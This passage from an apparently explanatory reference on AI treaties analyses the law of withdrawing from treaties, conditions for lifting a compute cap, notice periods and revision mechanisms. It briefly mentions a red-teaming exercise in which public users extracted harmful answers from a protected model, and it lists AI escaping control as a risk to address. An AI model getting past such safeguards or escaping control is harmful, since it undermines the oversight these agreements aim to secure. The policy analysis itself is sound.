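The draft offers such teams little protection. Its article on training says the technical body "may" create exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, and the United States or China can veto them. The separate article on research expressly permits applied work, such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling, but does not mention research on making AI safe. The version from If Anyone Builds It invites governments to fund safety research but does not exempt it from the research ban. Scher and colleagues clearly want this research to continue, since they propose to use the pause for it, but the officials enforcing the agreement would have to apply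 its text.

The draft treats whistleblowers much better than it treats safety researchers. Members must protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum, and any contract that forbids them to report violations is void. Negotiators could write a similar duty for safety researchers. Each member would have to allow good-faith safety research up to a stated amount of computation if the team registered the project, secured the model and reported dangerous findings privately.

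The history of digital locks suggests that the protection should cover people who supply tools or help, because the lack of tools and help made many American exemptions hard to use. The protection should also override terms of service that let a company close the account of a researcher who follows the rules. The Copyright Office had no power to override such terms.

Copyright is a poor guide to how broad the protection should be. A person who opens a tractor's software to repair it endangers few others, whereas a safety team might discover a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model. A company could also describe ordinary development as safety research to escape the limits. A ceiling on computation and a right of inspection would reduce these risks, but some discoveries will improve both safety and capability. The draft requires each member to provide a secure channel for reporting accidental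 discoveries of a restricted kind. It does not expressly protect researchers who use the channel from punishment, so they would have a reason not to report what they find.

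## How an early AI agreement could be revised or ended

An AI agreement built on compute thresholds would need frequent changes, and some of its duties might prove mistaken. Negotiators can write rules for revising or leaving the agreement. If they don't, general treaty law supplies a few rules, and these make leaving difficult.

### What happens if the text is silent

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the default rules for leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 lets a state leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The state must then give twelve months' notice.

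Article 56 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is vague because its drafters disagreed. According to *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012), the British lawyer Humphrey Waldock proposed one list of treaties that states could normally leave, such as trade agreements and alliances, and another of treaties that should run indefinitely, including disarmament treaties. The convention adopted neither list. But a limit on dangerous AI resembles disarmament more than trade, so a government would have a weak case for leaving an AI agreement that has no exit clause. The United States has never ratified the convention, and lawyers dispute whether Article 56 also binds states outside it.

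North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1997. The treaty has no exit clause, and the UN Secretary-General took the view that North Korea needed the consent of every other party. North Korea apparently gave up trying to leave, since it filed an overdue report under the treaty in 2000. But staying had few consequences for it, because nobody could force it to respect those rights.

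Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave a treaty because circumstances have changed, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform.

Hungary relied on the changed-circumstances rule in 1992 to justify ending a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. It cited political change, the project's poor economics and new knowledge about environmental damage. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997. It found that the political and economic conditions of 1977 were not closely enough tied to the treaty's purpose, and that advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen. Binder (2022), in *The 25th Anniversary of the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Case*, concludes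 that the rule is of very limited use to a state with environmental concerns.

The rule would probably help even less with AI. Negotiators who set a compute threshold already know that training methods improve quickly, so a government could hardly call that progress unforeseen.

### Conditions for relaxing the limits

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper from July 2026, is the most detailed study of how an AI agreement should end. Finke assumes a cap on training computation like the one Scher and colleagues proposed. In this scenario, China and the members of NATO have signed the agreement, but some countries outside it could still develop advanced AI. Because no member can switch off another's chips, governments comply mainly to protect their reputations.

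Finke surveyed nine treaties, three on the environment (the two ozone treaties and the Paris Agreement) and six on weapons (the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, START, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons). None sets a test for deciding that its purpose has been achieved and its limits can end. They mostly cover how a state can leave before that point. Several of the arms treaties let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Notice periods range from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty.

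Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI cap by four criteria. A condition is accurate if it tracks whether the danger has fallen, even when companies try hard to meet it only on paper. It is verifiable if there can be no dispute about whether it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if a government that changes its mind has a plausible way out, and it has precedent if earlier treaties used it successfully. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

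| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the text | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
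| Conditions that a new body sets later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as unemployment and cyberattacks. It scores best on accuracy, but negotiators would struggle to define it. They could ask a council of experts to decide, though a government might weigh job losses against human extinction differently from the council. They could also require a test, but tests can miss weaknesses. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

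The absence of incidents is a weaker condition for lifting the cap than its scores suggest. One database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause more incidents. Finke accepts that it may be unclear whether to blame the AI system, its user or its maker, which is hard to reconcile with a "high" score for verifiability. A period without incidents under the cap would also provide little evidence about the safety of much stronger models.

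Finke recommends the last condition in the table. The cap would apply for five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions under which development could safely resume. These would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then have to accept the conditions, and if they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke would impose limits at once and leave the conditions for lifting them until later, unlike the ozone convention of 1985, which postponed the limits themselves until governments knew more.

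This approach suits a subject on which experts disagree, but a government that hoped to race ahead could end the cap by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing the extension. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could decide instead of all of them, but the United States and China would presumably both insist on belonging to it.

The study also concentrates on how to loosen the cap, although a fixed cap in effect loosens as training becomes more efficient. The draft agreement assumes that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a cap left unchanged for five years would permit a model that would have needed 243 times the capped amount of computation at signing. The new organisation would therefore need the power to tighten the cap long before it finished deciding when to relax it.

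### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke would let a party withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave before that country caught up. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

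Four months' notice of withdrawal is fairly short. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed the notice periods in 86 agreements, and four months falls at the 28th percentile, so most of those agreements require longer notice. The 86 are presumably the agreements with exit clauses in the paper's random sample of 142, since Helfer reports that 60% of the sample had one. More than half of the security agreements in the sample had none. Most of the 142 agreements were bilateral, and they covered many subjects, so the percentile shows what is usual but not what would suit an AI agreement.

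Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice to make sure that a state that leaves cannot compete, whereas Finke wants members to be able to leave in time to compete. During that year, the departing state would have to transfer its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to approved holders abroad or make them permanently inoperable.

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes withdrawal clauses as insurance that makes states more willing to join, and long notice periods as protection against sudden opportunism by other states. One notice period cannot fully serve both purposes. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States gave four months' notice, China would have less time to prepare than it needed to catch up.

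### Five tools compared

Negotiators could combine several tools for changing an agreement.

| Tool | Who could block a change | How a party could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Any party whose consent is needed for renewal; the limits then lapse | Demand concessions for renewing, or stockpile chips for the day after expiry |
| Review conference | Any party, if the conference decides by consensus | Drag out the talks while a mistaken or outdated rule stays in force |
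| Technical annex changed by vote | A large enough minority, or any party with a veto | Weaken a limit by redefining a term, or restrict a method that mainly a rival uses |
| Withdrawal on notice | Nobody | Threaten to leave in order to win concessions, or leave shortly before a breakthrough |
| Framework convention with protocols | Any party, if adopting a protocol needs consensus; otherwise each can stay out of it | Take credit for joining the convention, then stall the protocols |

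An expiry date forces governments to reconsider an agreement, but they may either extend it or let it lapse. The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a term of ten years and could be extended by no more than five. The two governments completed the extension in February 2021, two days before the deadline. Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending participation, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The Hague ban on bombing from balloons also lapsed after its fixed term, and several powers refused to renew it once aircraft had become useful.

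Review conferences carry less risk but usually achieve less. The parties to the NPT meet every five years and have never amended it. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have mainly used their conferences to adopt voluntary measures. Scher and colleagues' draft calls for a conference every three years, where members outside the executive council may recommend changes. Only the council, initially the United States and China, can amend the agreement, and it does so by consensus on behalf of all members.

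The draft lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to weaken them. But either country can also use its veto to stop members from tightening a cap. As training becomes more efficient, an unchanged cap allows more capable models, so a country that wants a looser cap can get the same effect by blocking updates.

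The Montreal Protocol handles this problem better. A qualified majority can tighten existing limits for everyone, and the original 50% cut was automatic unless members voted to stop it. An AI agreement could lower its cap by a set proportion each year unless most members, including both leading powers, agreed to pause the cuts. The schedule would depend on an uncertain forecast of progress, but no government could stop it alone.

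Withdrawal clauses are common: Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found them in 70% of a sample of agreements. Only about 6% had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or time limit. States seldom withdraw, however. Helfer reports 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 from a set of 5,416 multilateral agreements, but only 191 of those agreements had ever lost a member. A threat to leave can be enough to win changes. The United States went further in the 1970s and 1980s, when it left the UN's labour and cultural organisations to press them to change, and it later rejoined.

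Schmidt found in *Damaged Relations* that after a state leaves a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, most organisations survive the loss of one member because the others adapt or band together. An agreement to limit advanced AI would be more fragile, since it would lose most of its purpose if either the United States or China left.

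### A framework convention for AI

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas say they think the most workable model for a global AI treaty is a framework convention, like the one on the ozone layer. They argue that vague initial duties could keep the United States and its allies in the same system as China and developing countries, which might otherwise form rival systems. Governments could also wait for better evidence before settling the details. A single detailed treaty might lock in mistakes for decades, because multilateral treaties are so hard to amend.

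The main drawback is delay. The UN climate convention took effect in 1994, but its Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years later and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years later. The ozone treaties were much faster, with the protocol adopted less than three years after the convention. Villalobos and Maas also warn that governments may treat weak initial duties as all they ever have to do.

One proposal is a hybrid convention. It would contain precise, enforceable duties wherever governments already agree, and it would list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. An institution would check compliance from the start, and countries that complied could receive better access to markets or to the benefits of AI.

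The hybrid would depend on how far governments agree. Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and suggest banning advanced systems that could make long-range plans or might pursue goals their developers did not intend. Governments can easily endorse the wording of the resolutions without accepting such a ban. A deadline can oblige them to negotiate a protocol, but they may still fail to agree on one. A framework convention that set no limits at the start would leave companies free to build systems that pose extreme risks while the talks continued.

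### How quickly governments must correct a mistake

The following calculation is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *p* be the chance that the harm comes, *B* the benefit of having the rule in place by then, *M* the yearly cost of a mistaken rule, and *T* the number of years until governments correct it. If the harm comes, the rule brings a benefit of *B*. If it doesn't, the rule costs *M* each year until somebody removes it. Acting early pays on average if

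*pB* > (1 − *p*)*MT*

With *p* = 0.2, *B* = 100 and *M* = 5, the left side is 20 and the right side is 4*T*, so governments must be able to correct a mistake in under five years. Congress restored the right to unlock mobile phones in about eighteen months, which would be fast enough, but the Marrakesh Treaty for blind readers took effect almost twenty years after the WCT was adopted, far too slow for this limit.

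How long governments can take to correct a mistake depends heavily on *p*, the chance of harm. If it is 50%, they can take up to twenty years, but at 5% they have only about one. Someone who doubts the danger therefore has good reason to insist on quick correction, and a reliable way to revise the agreement might persuade a sceptical government to join.

The formula leaves out the option of waiting. Governments might adopt a better rule later, so *B* should count only the extra benefit of having one early. A rule can also be mistaken even if the harm occurs, as when the 1996 treaties relied on digital locks that did little to stop file sharing. *T* can also change after a rule is adopted, because the rule may become harder to remove as it gains defenders. This happened with the American ban on breaking digital locks.

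Its most serious omission is mistaken relaxation. A procedure that lets governments remove a bad rule quickly also lets them remove a good one. Let *q* be the chance that they drop a needed rule before the harm comes. The condition then becomes

*p*(1 − *q*)*B* > (1 − *p*)*MT*

If easier revision cuts *T* to three years, acting early is still worthwhile only if *q* is below 40%. If the harm is catastrophic, with *B* at, say, 10,000 instead of 100, each additional percentage point in *q* does as much damage, on average, as leaving a mistaken rule in place for five more years. When a harm can't be undone, preventing a mistaken relaxation may matter much more than quickly correcting an unnecessary rule.

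### Whether easy exit would undo the restraint

A government would be most tempted to leave an AI agreement when its country's developers believed they were close to a decisive advance, which is also when the limits would matter most. The usual clause limiting withdrawal to extraordinary events would not stop it, because the departing state generally decides for itself whether such events have occurred. Once the notice period ended, it could begin training models in data centres it already had.

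The agreement could weaken before any state left. Helfer notes that states invest less in complying with a treaty if they expect their partners to leave. Under an AI agreement, each side might keep spare chips and a research team ready in case the other withdrew, and each would see the other's preparations as a sign of bad faith. One departure can also lead to another. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits.

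Scher and colleagues propose severe consequences for withdrawal. A state that withdrew would lose its large chip clusters, and other countries could sabotage or bomb its facilities if credible evidence showed it was trying to build superintelligence. As stronger options, they mention switches that the United States and China could install to let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or chips that would need regular approval from several countries to keep working.

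These barriers address the danger directly, but some depend on the departing state's cooperation. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The United States or China could refuse to hand over its chips, and an attack on either could start a nuclear war. Mutual switches would not need the departing state's consent, but governments might reject an agreement that gave a rival such power over their economies. Helfer and Finke warn that if leaving is too difficult, governments may cheat instead. Cheating would be worse than open withdrawal because the other members would have no warning.

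A strong objection to a four-month notice period, and to any expiry date that ends the limits by default, is that states could escape the limits too easily. Negotiators can make mistakes easier to correct without making the main limit easier to abandon. For example, a technical body could quickly exempt a harmless kind of medical research or fix a faulty definition of a chip, while raising the cap would require positive evidence of safety and the consent of both leading powers. With a longer notice period, inspectors could stay longer, because a departing state's duties continue until its notice expires.

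Under such rules, the country with the best existing models might block a justified increase in the cap because the cap protected its lead. Finke's two-year extension could be adapted to limit this problem. The extension could take effect automatically if the parties failed to agree after five years, and the limits would lapse only if the parties were still deadlocked when the extension ended. A government that wanted to end the limits sooner would have to give notice and leave openly.
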